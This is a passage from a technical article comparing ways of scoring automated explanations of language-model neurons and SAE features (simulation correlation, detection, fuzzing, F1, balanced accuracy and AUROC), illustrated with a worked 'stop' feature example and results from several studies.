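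The length of the test windows also affects the score. Chen cut windows of 17 and 64 tokens around the same occurrences of 43 GPT-2 features and scored them with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers. The short windows scored 0.084 higher on average, whether or not the strongest activation was in the middle. This may be because a longer window contains more tokens where the feature is inactive and the simulator can wrongly predict activation.

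### Credit within and between contexts

A pooled correlation reflects both the ability to recognise which contexts have high activations overall and the ability to find the right tokens inside each context. Chen separates the two with a standard result from statistics.

Let $a_{st}$ be the real activation at token $t$ of context $s$, which has $n_s$ tokens, and let $\hat a_{st}$ be the prediction. Let $\bar a_s$ be the mean activation in context $s$ and $\bar a$ the mean over all tokens, with the same notation for the predictions. Each activation's distance from the overall mean has two parts:

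$$a_{st} - \bar a = (a_{st} - \bar a_s) + (\bar a_s - \bar a)$$

Inside a context, the first parts add up to zero and the second part is constant. When the products of real and predicted deviations are added up, the terms that mix the two kinds therefore cancel:

$$\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a}) = \sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a_s)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a}_s) + \sum_s n_s(\bar a_s-\bar a)(\bar{\hat a}_s-\bar{\hat a})$$

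The variance splits in the same way. Subtracting the share that arises inside contexts leaves the share that comes from differences between context means, which is

$$\eta^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a_s)^2}{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}$$

for the real activations, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the corresponding share for the predictions. Let $r_w$ be the correlation between real and predicted deviations from the context means, pooled over all tokens, and $r_b$ the correlation between the real and predicted context means, weighted by context length. Dividing the sum above by the square root of the product of the two total sums of squares then gives

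$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w + \eta\,\hat\eta\;r_b$$

The first term is the credit earned within contexts and the second is the credit earned between them. For the "stop" feature, $\eta$ is 0.335, and the scores on all four contexts divide as follows:

| Explanation | $r_w$ | $r_b$ | Credit within | Credit between | Total $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.883 | 0.110 | 0.993 |
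| Broad | 0.812 | 0.570 | 0.742 | 0.046 | 0.788 |
| Narrow | 0.781 | 0.697 | 0.675 | 0.093 | 0.768 |

An explanation that identifies the right contexts but not the tokens can earn only the second kind of credit. Predicting 10 on every token of the two activating contexts scores 0.331, and no prediction that is constant within each context can score above $\eta$. This credit can be deserved, because "legal documents" is a useful description of a feature that fires somewhere in legal documents, even if it doesn't identify the token. But we need the split to tell whether a pooled score of 0.3 comes from a description of this kind or from a weak prediction of individual tokens.

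For Chen's 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, tested on top-and-random text, GPT-4's simulator had an average overall correlation of 0.160, with an average $r_w$ of 0.143 and $r_b$ of 0.270. The average $\eta$ was 0.288, so predicting each context's true mean for every token in it would have scored higher than the simulator. Jev averaged 0.197 with the same explanations and contexts. About 0.010 of its 0.037 lead over GPT-4 came from within contexts and 0.027 from between them, so Jev did better mostly by identifying which contexts had high activations. Jev had no detectable lead by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values.

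The balance was different when Chen tested 49 features of a GPT-2 SAE on 64-token windows, half of them random. Jev scored 0.331, of which 0.285 came from within contexts.

### Does simulation favour recall?

EleutherAI objects that simulation is biased towards recall, because a simulator with a broad explanation could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. This does not happen in the four-context test, where the broad explanation scores 0.788 and the narrow one 0.768, so a false alarm lowers the score about as much as a miss. Removing the bus-stop context raises the broad explanation's score to 0.993, the same as the exact one's, but barely changes the narrow one's, which is 0.763, so the bias comes from the choice of test text.

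The formula itself treats the two errors alike. Suppose that the feature is either on or off at each token, that the predictions are too, and that silent tokens vastly outnumber active ones. In terms of the four counts from the first section, taken over tokens, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} \approx \sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$$

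The approximation holds because the number of true negatives, $TN$, is so large that it cancels. Swapping precision and recall doesn't change the approximate score. If ordinary uses of "stop" were nine times as common as negated ones, the broad explanation would have a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, and would score only about 0.32 on a large random sample. A sample of a few strongly activating passages and a few random ones would probably contain no ordinary "stop", and the explanation would then score close to 1.

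Oikarinen and colleagues support this reading. They tested 18 measures with added and deleted labels, and only five passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision–recall curve. In their work with human raters, they argue that testing only highly activating inputs is equivalent to measuring recall, since it doesn't measure whether the concept also appears where activations are low.

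High-scoring explanations missed many activating strings in Huang and colleagues' yes/no test, which suggests that even this recall is limited. An explanation can cover all the strongest activations and still miss most of what activates the neuron.

EleutherAI says that detection and fuzzing are also biased towards recall, because random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. Hard negatives would test precision better in all three protocols. In simulation, the correct prediction for every token in a hard negative is zero, so an explanation broad enough to match one of those tokens loses points.

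### The case for graded predictions

A better argument against simulation is that most explanations don't indicate how strongly a feature should activate. For example, "the word *stop* after a negation" gives a simulator no reason to predict an activation of 8 in one place and 10 in another. Any variation it adds depends on which examples it treats as typical, and this may have little to do with the feature.

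The argument in favour starts with a finding in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that cause weaker activations are often very different, and can't be reliably predicted from those that cause the strongest. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as one weight for "dog" and another for "pet", and predict its activation from the probability that each concept is present. An explanation in this form does make claims about strength. For the "stop" feature, "10 for *stop* after *don't*, 8 after *won't*" would score exactly 1.

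Graded scoring therefore suits units that have a wide range of meaningful activations and whose explanations describe that range. Neurons often have such a range. SAE features have one less often because they are usually inactive, and the short explanations in use today rarely describe it. So for most SAE features, simulation gives roughly the same information as a yes/no test on each token, except that the tokens with the strongest activations affect the score more.

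### Scores on GPT-2 XL

The simulation scores in the first large set, from the 2023 work, were low. Choi and colleagues give their average as 0.151. Chen's sample of 400 neurons has a mean of 0.160 and a median of 0.099. Only about 0.3% of all the neurons scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of those not very interesting.

Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fell towards the later layers of GPT-2 XL, and fell sharply when the subject model was larger. Scores were higher on top-and-random text than on random text alone, but top-and-random text contains more of the strong activations that GPT-4 used to write its explanations, so the higher scores mainly reflect behaviour near the top of the activation range.

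For comparison, the OpenAI team also built a token lookup table, which stores a neuron's average activation for each token and predicts that value whenever the token appears, regardless of context. As another baseline, they had GPT-4 write an explanation from the table's top entries. A table built from the four "stop" contexts would predict 6 for every "stop", the average of 10, 8 and 0. Since scale doesn't affect the score, the table would get 0.788, the same as the broad explanation. An explanation should beat the table if it captures the role of context, but not if it merely names a token. The table is therefore a more informative baseline than zero, particularly in early layers, where many units respond to single tokens.

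One experiment tested whether the low scores came from explaining individual neurons rather than combinations of them. The team started with random combinations of neurons in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain each one, then adjusted the combination to correlate better with the simulator's predictions, and repeated both steps several times. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting combinations averaged 0.718 on top-and-random text, against 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. GPT-4 could evidently explain and simulate some combinations well, so the choice of neurons as units was a large part of the problem. But the procedure selected combinations for high scores, so 0.718 is a poor guide to what typical combinations would score.

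OpenAI reported that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's response. More capable explainers also scored higher, but GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those of humans. Larger simulators did better too, but not as well as humans. These results concern GPT-4 as of 2023, and later models may well do better. OpenAI also checked the correlation against a causal measure, ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones.

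### Trained simulators

Prompting a general-purpose model to simulate a neuron requires a large model and a long prompt. Choi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for the task instead. Their simulator reads a description followed by ordinary text and outputs a value from 0 to 10 at each token, where a language model would normally predict the next token. It needs no worked examples or placeholders. Choi and colleagues aimed to describe all 458,752 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

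Ideally, the training data would have paired real activations with correct descriptions, but nobody had correct descriptions for thousands of neurons. The team worked around this in two stages:

1. They trained a first simulator on about 2,100 neurons, pairing each passage with a description chosen at random from those an explainer had proposed for that neuron.
2. They used this simulator to find the best description for each of 2,000 other neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

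The final simulator scored each candidate description by its pooled correlation over 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones. For one neuron, the candidates ranged from "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, to a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. Differences this large make the score useful for choosing among descriptions of the same neuron, where every candidate has the same simulator and test text.

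Scores from different simulators are much harder to compare. For 100 neurons, Choi and colleagues scored automatic and human descriptions with the trained simulator and with a prompted Llama 3.1 70B:

| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted, 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Changing the simulator moved the scores by more than 0.2, while the scores for automatic and human descriptions differed by 0.06 or less. The automatic descriptions scored higher with both simulators, which is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the simulator's training. The comparison was uneven, though, because the automatic method chose the best of 25 candidates for each neuron, while the human expert, who could also use the simulator to refine the wording, wrote about three. Most of the test text again activated the neurons strongly, so neither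 column measures how well the descriptions cover weaker activity.

A simulator trained on thousands of pairs of descriptions and activations may also learn regularities that no human reader would infer from the words. Choi and colleagues warn that it could then give higher scores to descriptions that are less interpretable to people. They propose, as one remedy, training on activations that humans predict from the description. Until someone does this, it seems sensible to score a sample with an untrained simulator as well, as they did.

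### Scoring directions that have no label

Later work uses trained simulators to evaluate other explanation methods. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe directions inside Llama 3.1 8B. The explainer receives the direction, inserted as if it were a word in the prompt, and describes it without seeing example text. The explainer and the simulator both learned from Neuronpedia labels, and the simulator followed Choi and colleagues' method.

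Their score differs from the pooled correlation in two ways. They correlate real and predicted activations within each passage and then average over passages, so an explanation gets no credit for predicting differences between passages. They also measure activation as the inner product of the direction with the model's internal state. This value can be negative and is rarely exactly zero, so the scores depend much less on separating inactive tokens from active ones.

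They evaluated descriptions of 1,550 SAE features that the explainers had not trained on, both by this correlation and by having a language model judge how similar each description was to Neuronpedia's label:

| Source of the description | Similarity to label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 |
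| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five attempts | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Neuronpedia's own label | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The trained explainer scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned to imitate. The untrained model's descriptions resembled the labels least but predicted activations a little better than labels borrowed from similar features. A description's similarity to an existing label is therefore an imperfect measure of how well it predicts activations, and the labels themselves could be improved.

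The simulation score is most useful when there are no reference labels to compare descriptions with. Li and colleagues also had their explainers describe the model's complete internal state at a token, for which no public catalogue has labels. The explainer built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 on this task, and the one built from Qwen3 8B scored 0.21. Their scores on SAE features were much closer, at 0.45 and 0.41.

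## Detecting which contexts activate a feature

A simulator answers once per token. A detection scorer answers only once per context, with a yes or a no.

### The prompt and the answers

In their published prompt, Paulo and colleagues tell the scorer to act as a linguistics researcher, decide which of several texts have a certain feature, and reply with only a list of 1s and 0s. The prompt then gives a few solved examples, followed by the explanation being tested and five contexts in shuffled order, with no tokens highlighted. A reply of [1,0,0,0,1] means the scorer predicts that the feature is active in the first and last contexts. With 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts per feature, one score takes 40 such prompts.

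The published prompt has two minor flaws. It instructs the scorer to answer 1 if the sentence is "correctly labeled", which makes sense for fuzzing but not for contexts without labels. It also includes a solved example that leaves it unclear how strictly to read an explanation. The explanation is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", and the sample answer is 1 for a text about a tight end and for one about tackles and guards, but 0 for one about a defensive end. Every feature gets the same prompt, so these flaws probably affect comparisons between features less than the absolute scores.

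A program then compares the list with the recorded activations. The correct answer for a passage is 1 if the feature activates anywhere in it, even weakly.

Other projects vary the format. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), the scorer sees four active and four inactive contexts together and returns the numbers of those that match the explanation, or "None". Delisle and Tan put one excerpt in each prompt and ask for a yes or a no. Separate prompts take more calls, but they keep the answers from influencing each other. A scorer that sees five contexts at once may assume that two or three must be active and adjust its answers to fit. Its errors would then not be independent, and the standard error of 0.03 calculated earlier for 200 contexts would be only approximate.

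### Scoring the "stop" feature

Many detection results use the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and it ignores true negatives. For a scorer that applies each explanation perfectly, the four "stop" contexts give:

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
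|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broad | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Narrow | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Broad, with unrelated text instead of "bus stop" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two faulty explanations have the same balanced accuracy, but the broad one has a higher F1 score. Without the bus stop example, neither metric penalizes the broad explanation.

An explanation can also score well on detection while naming the wrong token. Suppose the explanation is that the feature fires on "don't" and "won't" when "stop" comes next. This description matches the right two contexts, so it scores 1. A simulator that followed it would predict 10 on "don't" and "won't" and 0 on "stop", which gives a correlation of −0.11. Paulo and colleagues call detection more "forgiving" than simulation for this reason.

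Whether this is a weakness depends on what the explanation is for. The exact token matters for tracing how a model computes its next word, but not for using a feature to find legal documents. In *Beyond Token Scale*, there is no exact token to identify, because each feature has a single activation for a whole 128-token context. The paper also instructs the explainer not to look for a trigger token, so detection tests exactly what the explanation describes.

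### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports plain accuracy, the share of contexts that the scorer got right. EleutherAI chose balanced accuracy because its test had 50 activating contexts and only 20 silent ones. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, chose F1, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also reports F1 for detection. These numbers are not interchangeable, as a scorer that ignores the explanation and always gives the same answer demonstrates:

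| Test | Constant answer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 active, 100 silent | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 50 active, 20 silent | Yes | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 active, 10 silent | No | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |

Only balanced accuracy has a fixed expected value, 0.5, for an uninformative scorer. On an evenly split test, a scorer can get an F1 of 0.67 by labeling every context as activating, so readers need to know the mix of contexts to interpret an F1 score.

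### Using the scorer's probabilities

A language model that answers "yes" also assigns a probability to "no", and the two together show how confident it is. Delisle and Tan take the log odds,

$$s = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

after combining the different tokens that can begin each answer. They then compute the AUROC, which depends only on how well $s$ ranks active contexts above silent ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) plots the whole curve behind this number, which traces the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off between yes and no moves.

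AUROC depends only on how the scorer ranks the contexts, so it doesn't fall when the scorer's probabilities are all low. Suppose a scorer is given the exact explanation and assigns probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30 to the two active "stop" contexts, and 0.10 and 0.01 to the two inactive ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies all four as inactive, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. But its AUROC is 1, because both active contexts rank above both inactive ones.

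The same property can hide a fault in the explanation. Given the broad explanation "the word *stop*", a scorer might assign 0.95 to "don't stop", 0.90 to "won't stop", 0.85 to the bus stop and 0.02 to the rain. The yes/no answers still give 0.75, but the AUROC is again 1 because the scorer ranked the verb above the noun, perhaps because the verb is a more typical use of the word. The explanation therefore gets a perfect AUROC even though it doesn't distinguish the verb from the noun.

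If the scorer gives only yes or no, AUROC and balanced accuracy are the same number. With a hit rate $h$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, an active context beats a silent one with probability $h(1-f)$, and they tie with probability $hf + (1-h)(1-f)$. Counting ties as half gives

$$h(1-f) + \tfrac12\big[hf + (1-h)(1-f)\big] = \tfrac12\big(h + 1 - f\big)$$

which is balanced accuracy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) defines the detection score as the area under the curve of a binary classifier, for example, and the meaning of that definition depends on whether the scorer returns probabilities or bare answers.

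### Rare features and false alarms

Detection tests contain far more active contexts than ordinary text does. Suppose a feature is active in one context in 10,000, and the scorer labels 90% of active contexts and 5% of silent ones as active. The scorer's balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925, which seems very good.

A million ordinary contexts would include 100 active ones and 999,900 silent ones. The scorer would find 90 of the 100 but would also say yes to 49,995 silent contexts. Of its 50,085 positive answers, only 90 would be right, or about 0.18%. The same scorer looks very different depending on how common the feature is and which measure is in use:

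| Share of contexts active | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.950 | 0.925 | 0.154 | 0.263 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.925 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.950 | 0.925 | 0.0018 | 0.0036 | 0.04 |

Accuracy actually rises as the feature gets rarer, although by the last row a scorer that always said no would reach 0.9999.

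Which row applies also depends on context length, because a feature can be active in a larger share of longer contexts. A feature that fires on one token in 2,600, the average in the earlier example of a large dictionary, can be active in at most 1.2% of 32-token contexts but in up to 10% of 256-token ones.

Balanced accuracy is the probability that the scorer picks the active context when given one random active context and one random silent one, if it tosses a coin whenever it would give both the same answer. This is a fair basis for comparing two explanations of the same feature. But a high score doesn't mean that a passage matching the explanation will probably activate the feature, though most people would read a score of 0.925 that way.

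A perfect score on 100 random silent contexts would not show that the false-alarm rate is low enough either, because a scorer with a 3% false-alarm rate has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting them all right. In the million-context example, only 0.3% of that scorer's positive answers would be correct, even if it found every active context. For half of them to be correct with a hit rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require about 33,000 random silent contexts without a single false alarm.

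False alarms may come from a vague explanation or from errors by the scorer, and the score doesn't separate the two. Reporting the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the feature's frequency would at least let readers calculate the precision.

An explanation can also pass a detection test while fitting many other features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes an easily computed correction, which divides the detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. This is crude, because if three features share an explanation and each scores 0.9, each score drops to 0.3, although the explanation might be correct for all three. The paper also proposes a more careful method, which finds the features whose activity overlaps most with the target feature's and pairs the target's contexts with contexts of those features. The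 score is the share of pairs in which the scorer judges that the explanation fits the target's context better.

### The SAEBench test

Researchers often encounter detection through a benchmark such as *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which has eight tests for comparing whole SAEs. Its automated interpretability test is a small version of detection that covers 1,000 features per SAE, using activations from 2 million tokens of the Pile.

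*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure. The code cuts windows of 21 tokens, with ten on either side of a chosen token. For each feature, it takes 12 windows around the strongest activations, seven around other activations, sampled with probability proportional to their strength, and ten at random. The explainer gets ten of the strongest windows and five of the weighted ones. The scorer, GPT-4o mini, gets the remaining two of each kind and the ten random windows, shuffled and without highlighting. It returns the numbers of the windows it predicts are active, or "None". The score is its accuracy over the 14 windows.

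If the feature is inactive in all ten random windows, a reply of "None" is right for 10 of the 14 windows and scores 0.71. The only possible scores between this and 1 are 0.79, 0.86 and 0.93. An explanation that fits the two strongest windows but neither of the weighted ones gets 0.86. Because the inactive windows are random, the broad explanation of the "stop" feature would nearly always get 1. A score of 0.71 is easy to misread because it would be close to the median for real explanations in Paulo and colleagues' evenly split tests, where guessing gives 0.5. In SAEBench, a scorer can get 0.71 without identifying any active windows.

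Fourteen answers also make for a noisy score. If the scorer's true accuracy on a feature is 0.85 and its errors are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{14}} \approx 0.095$$

so two features with scores of 0.79 and 0.93 may be equally well explained. The average over 1,000 features is much steadier. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, which limits the standard error of the average to 0.016, and in practice it should be well below that. The benchmark is meant for comparing SAEs, so this is a reasonable design. But averaging removes only the noise. If the test can't detect broad explanations for one feature, it can't detect them for a thousand.

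### Which measures notice a faulty explanation

The "stop" example has only four contexts, so its lessons may not hold for real units. We can check this for the detection measures with the same tests that Oikarinen and colleagues used on top-and-random sampling. These tests damage a unit's correct labels by adding or deleting positives.

The missing-labels test imitates an explanation that is too narrow by deleting each positive label with probability ½. The extra-labels test imitates one that is too broad by changing negative labels to positive. If $m$ of the $n$ labels are positive, each negative changes with probability $m/(n-m)$, which doubles the number of positives on average. The researchers rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1. To pass, a measure's score had to fall by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units from vision and language models and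 on simulated ones.

The last column below comes from a separate experiment on units whose function was already known. Each measure scored many pairs of units and explanations, and the number shows how consistently it ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result:

| Measure | Notices missing labels | Notices extra labels | Ranks correct pairs first |
|---|---|---|---|
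| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Area under precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Balanced accuracy and AUROC, two of the usual measures for detection, catch narrow explanations and often miss broad ones. The reason is rarity. Take an ideal unit that is active on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, with labels that match it perfectly. Doubling the labels adds false alarms on a fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the silent inputs, so balanced accuracy falls by only

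$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

If false positives double the number of positive labels, balanced accuracy falls by only 0.00005 for a unit active on one input in 10,000, even though half of the positive labels are now wrong. F1 falls by a third however rare the unit is, because it compares the false positives with the true positives and not with the many inputs where the unit is inactive. Deleting half of the positive labels lowers balanced accuracy by 0.25 at any frequency, which is why it does so well on the test that deletes labels.

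The test adds extra labels to random inputs, while an explanation that is too broad makes more systematic mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on an image classifier with real categories, replacing each class with the next larger category in a dictionary of word meanings. They describe the results as essentially identical, and no measure that failed the random version passed this one. But balanced accuracy detected the change for 65% of units, compared with none in the random version, and AUROC for 52%, compared with 17%. A real category can be much more than twice as large as the class it replaces, so some realistic mistakes are easier to detect than the random version suggests.

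### The case for correlation

Pearson correlation passed both tests and ranked correct explanations best, with an average place of 1.6 among 17 measures. Cosine similarity did nearly as well, scoring 0.87 for ranking, but it is too sensitive to constant shifts in activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one model, its ranking score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while correlation's did not change. Such a shift has no functional importance, because the next layer can absorb it.

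Oikarinen and colleagues treat their two tests as a minimum requirement, so passing them doesn't prove that a measure is good. The ranking experiment mostly used final-layer units, whose function is known because they represent the classifier's categories. Units in the middle of a network may behave differently. Still, the effect of rarity follows from the formulas and doesn't depend on the type of unit.

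The framework also covers cases with one activation and one label per input, rather than a prediction for every token, so a researcher could correlate a detection scorer's answers with the strongest activation in each context.

Changing the measure is not enough, however, if the test contexts stay the same. F1 and correlation passed these tests on inputs in their natural proportions. Quirke and colleagues chose F1 because SAE features are inactive far more often than active, but they computed it on 50 active and 50 silent contexts. On an evenly split test,

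$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{1 + h + f}$$

If an explanation covers twice as many contexts as it should and the feature is active in one context in 10,000, $f$ is about 0.0001. A scorer that applies the explanation perfectly gets 0.99995 on the even split, while its F1 on ordinary text would be 0.67. F1 is lower there because inactive contexts far outnumber active ones, and the even split removes that imbalance.

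A researcher can restore the natural proportions by weighting the two error rates with the feature's real frequency $p$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ph}{p + ph + (1-p)f}$$

This makes the score sensitive to broad explanations, but also to the scorer's errors. With the 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, even an exact explanation would get an F1 of 0.0036 and a correlation of 0.04, and a broad one would score almost the same. Oikarinen and colleagues had this problem with human raters, who gave the wrong label about 13% of the time. For rare concepts, such errors produce more false positives than true positives.

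They reduced the problem by collecting several ratings per input and combining them with Bayes' rule. Suppose that a concept is present in 1% of inputs and that raters make independent errors 13% of the time. After one yes, the probability that the concept is really present is

$$\frac{0.87 \times 0.01}{0.87 \times 0.01 + 0.13 \times 0.99} \approx 0.06$$

If all three ratings are yes, the estimated probability that the concept is present is about 0.75, whereas a majority vote would treat it as certainly present. Combining ratings this way cut the number needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about five. Asking one language model the same question three times would probably help less, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes.

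## Judging whether highlighted tokens are the active ones

An explanation can pass a detection test while naming the wrong token, so fuzzing tests the token directly. A program highlights one or more tokens in a passage, and the scorer judges whether every highlighted token fits the explanation. This combines the yes-or-no answer of detection with simulation's focus on particular tokens.

Simulating an SAE feature mostly means finding its active tokens, so fuzzing is closer to simulation than detection is. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing correlated with simulation more closely than their other scores did. Fuzzing is easier than simulation, though, because the scorer doesn't have to find the active tokens itself. In "please don't stop singing now", a simulator has to pick out one token of five, while a fuzzing scorer sees "stop" already highlighted and only has to judge whether it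 is active.

The faulty inputs that give fuzzing its name are wrongly highlighted passages, which EleutherAI hoped would expose specific weaknesses in an explanation.

### The prompt

Paulo and colleagues keep the role and answer format of their detection prompt but change the instructions. They tell the scorer that the passages contain the feature, that double angle brackets surround the parts that strongly represent it, and that some passages may be mislabeled. A passage is correct only if every marked token represents the feature. Any number of the passages may be correct, from none to all five.

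The sample answers use the same explanation as in detection, about American football positions and "specifically the tight end position". One incorrect passage has marks on "about" and "men". Another has marks on "defensive", which is part of a position's name, and on "to the", which is not, so one bad mark is enough for a 0. The correct passages have marks on "tight end", "running backs" and "guard", among others, so a scorer that follows these samples will treat "specifically the tight end position" as a loose hint. The two sets of samples are also inconsistent, because a text about a defensive end gets a 0 in the detection sample, while a mark on the "end" of "Defensive end" counts as correct in the fuzzing sample.

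### Where the wrong marks go

Correctly marked passages are easy to make, because the recorded activations show which tokens to highlight. The test also needs wrongly marked passages, and the term "fuzzing" is used for several ways of making them.

In its 2024 release, EleutherAI placed the incorrect highlights in passages that activated the feature. It took seven such passages from each tenth of the activation range and highlighted five correctly and two incorrectly, for a total of 50 correct and 20 incorrect passages. In each incorrect passage, it highlighted randomly chosen tokens on which the feature was inactive, using the average number of highlighted tokens across all the examples.

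Neuronpedia makes its negative examples by marking tokens in text where the feature doesn't fire at all. It describes the marked tokens as random and in the same proportion as in activating text, and it computes balanced accuracy. Chen ran its code, a modified copy of Delphi's predecessor, on 2,030 stored tests and found that the proportions differ. The code gives each negative as many marks as the positives have active tokens on average, rounded up, but in the positives it marks only the more strongly active tokens. On GPT-2 features, negatives had 3.6 marks on average and positives had 1.9, so a rule that only counts marks can often tell them apart.

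A typical stored GPT-2 test is also much smaller than Neuronpedia's description suggests, with 20 activating and five non-activating contexts instead of 100 of each. One mistake on a non-activating context therefore lowers the score by 0.1, and one on an activating context lowers it by 0.025. If the scorer is right on 80% of each kind, the score's standard error is 0.10.

EleutherAI's Delphi library now offers both kinds of negative. The default setting highlights tokens in non-activating text, while the alternative, "active", highlights inactive tokens in activating text. Two researchers using Delphi can therefore both report a "fuzzing score" after running different tests.

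*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes yet another version of fuzzing. According to its appendix, the scorer sees activating passages with some tokens masked, predicts whether each original token is likely to activate the feature, and receives an AUC over these token-level predictions. But the prompt printed in the same appendix is essentially that of Paulo and colleagues, with visible tokens between brackets and one answer per passage. Masking would make the test very different, because a scorer shown "please don't ___ singing now" would have to judge the hidden word from its surroundings, which ordinary fuzzing hardly tests. The printed prompt is probably the better guide to what the scorer did, since its instructions make no sense for hidden tokens. It also asks for bare 1s and 0s, which would make the AUC equal to the balanced accuracy. The paper calls fuzzing unreliable under every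 pipeline change tested, but because of this discrepancy it is not entirely clear which version of the test this applies to.

### Scoring the "stop" feature

The "stop" example shows how much the choice of negatives matters. The two correctly marked passages are "please don't **stop** singing now" and "they won't **stop** the work". The negatives can be:

- **Activating text:** the same two passages with one silent token marked at random, such as "please don't stop **singing** now".
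- **Silent text:** the bus-stop and rain passages with one token marked at random.
- **Lookalike mark:** the same bus-stop and rain passages, but with the mark always on "stop" in "the bus **stop** was empty".

The table also includes the explanation that names the wrong token, "*don't* or *won't* when *stop* comes next". For a scorer that applies each explanation perfectly, the average balanced accuracy is:

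| Explanation | Detection | Activating text | Silent text | Lookalike mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broad | 0.75 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Narrow | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wrong token | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fuzzing catches the wrong-token explanation, which detection missed completely. The scorer rejects both correct marks because they are on "stop". In activating text, it also accepts wrong marks whenever they fall on "don't" or "won't".

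The broad explanation does better on fuzzing than on detection. When the negatives come from activating text, it gets a perfect score, because every "stop" in the test follows a negation and every wrong mark is on some other word. When they come from silent text, it loses points only if the random mark lands on the bus "stop", which happens one time in five, so its average score is 0.95. Fuzzing mainly tests whether an explanation names the right token and barely tests what it says about the surrounding text.

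In realistic text the penalty almost disappears. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of silent contexts contain a single lookalike token, that each context has $L$ tokens, and that each negative has one random mark. The broad explanation's expected score, which was $1 - q/2$ on detection, is then

$$1 - \frac{q}{2L}$$

With 32-token contexts, the fuzzing penalty for the broad explanation is 1/32 of the detection penalty, which was already tiny. If each negative has two or more marks, the fuzzing penalty is exactly zero, because at least one mark must fall on a word other than the lookalike, which is enough to reject the passage.

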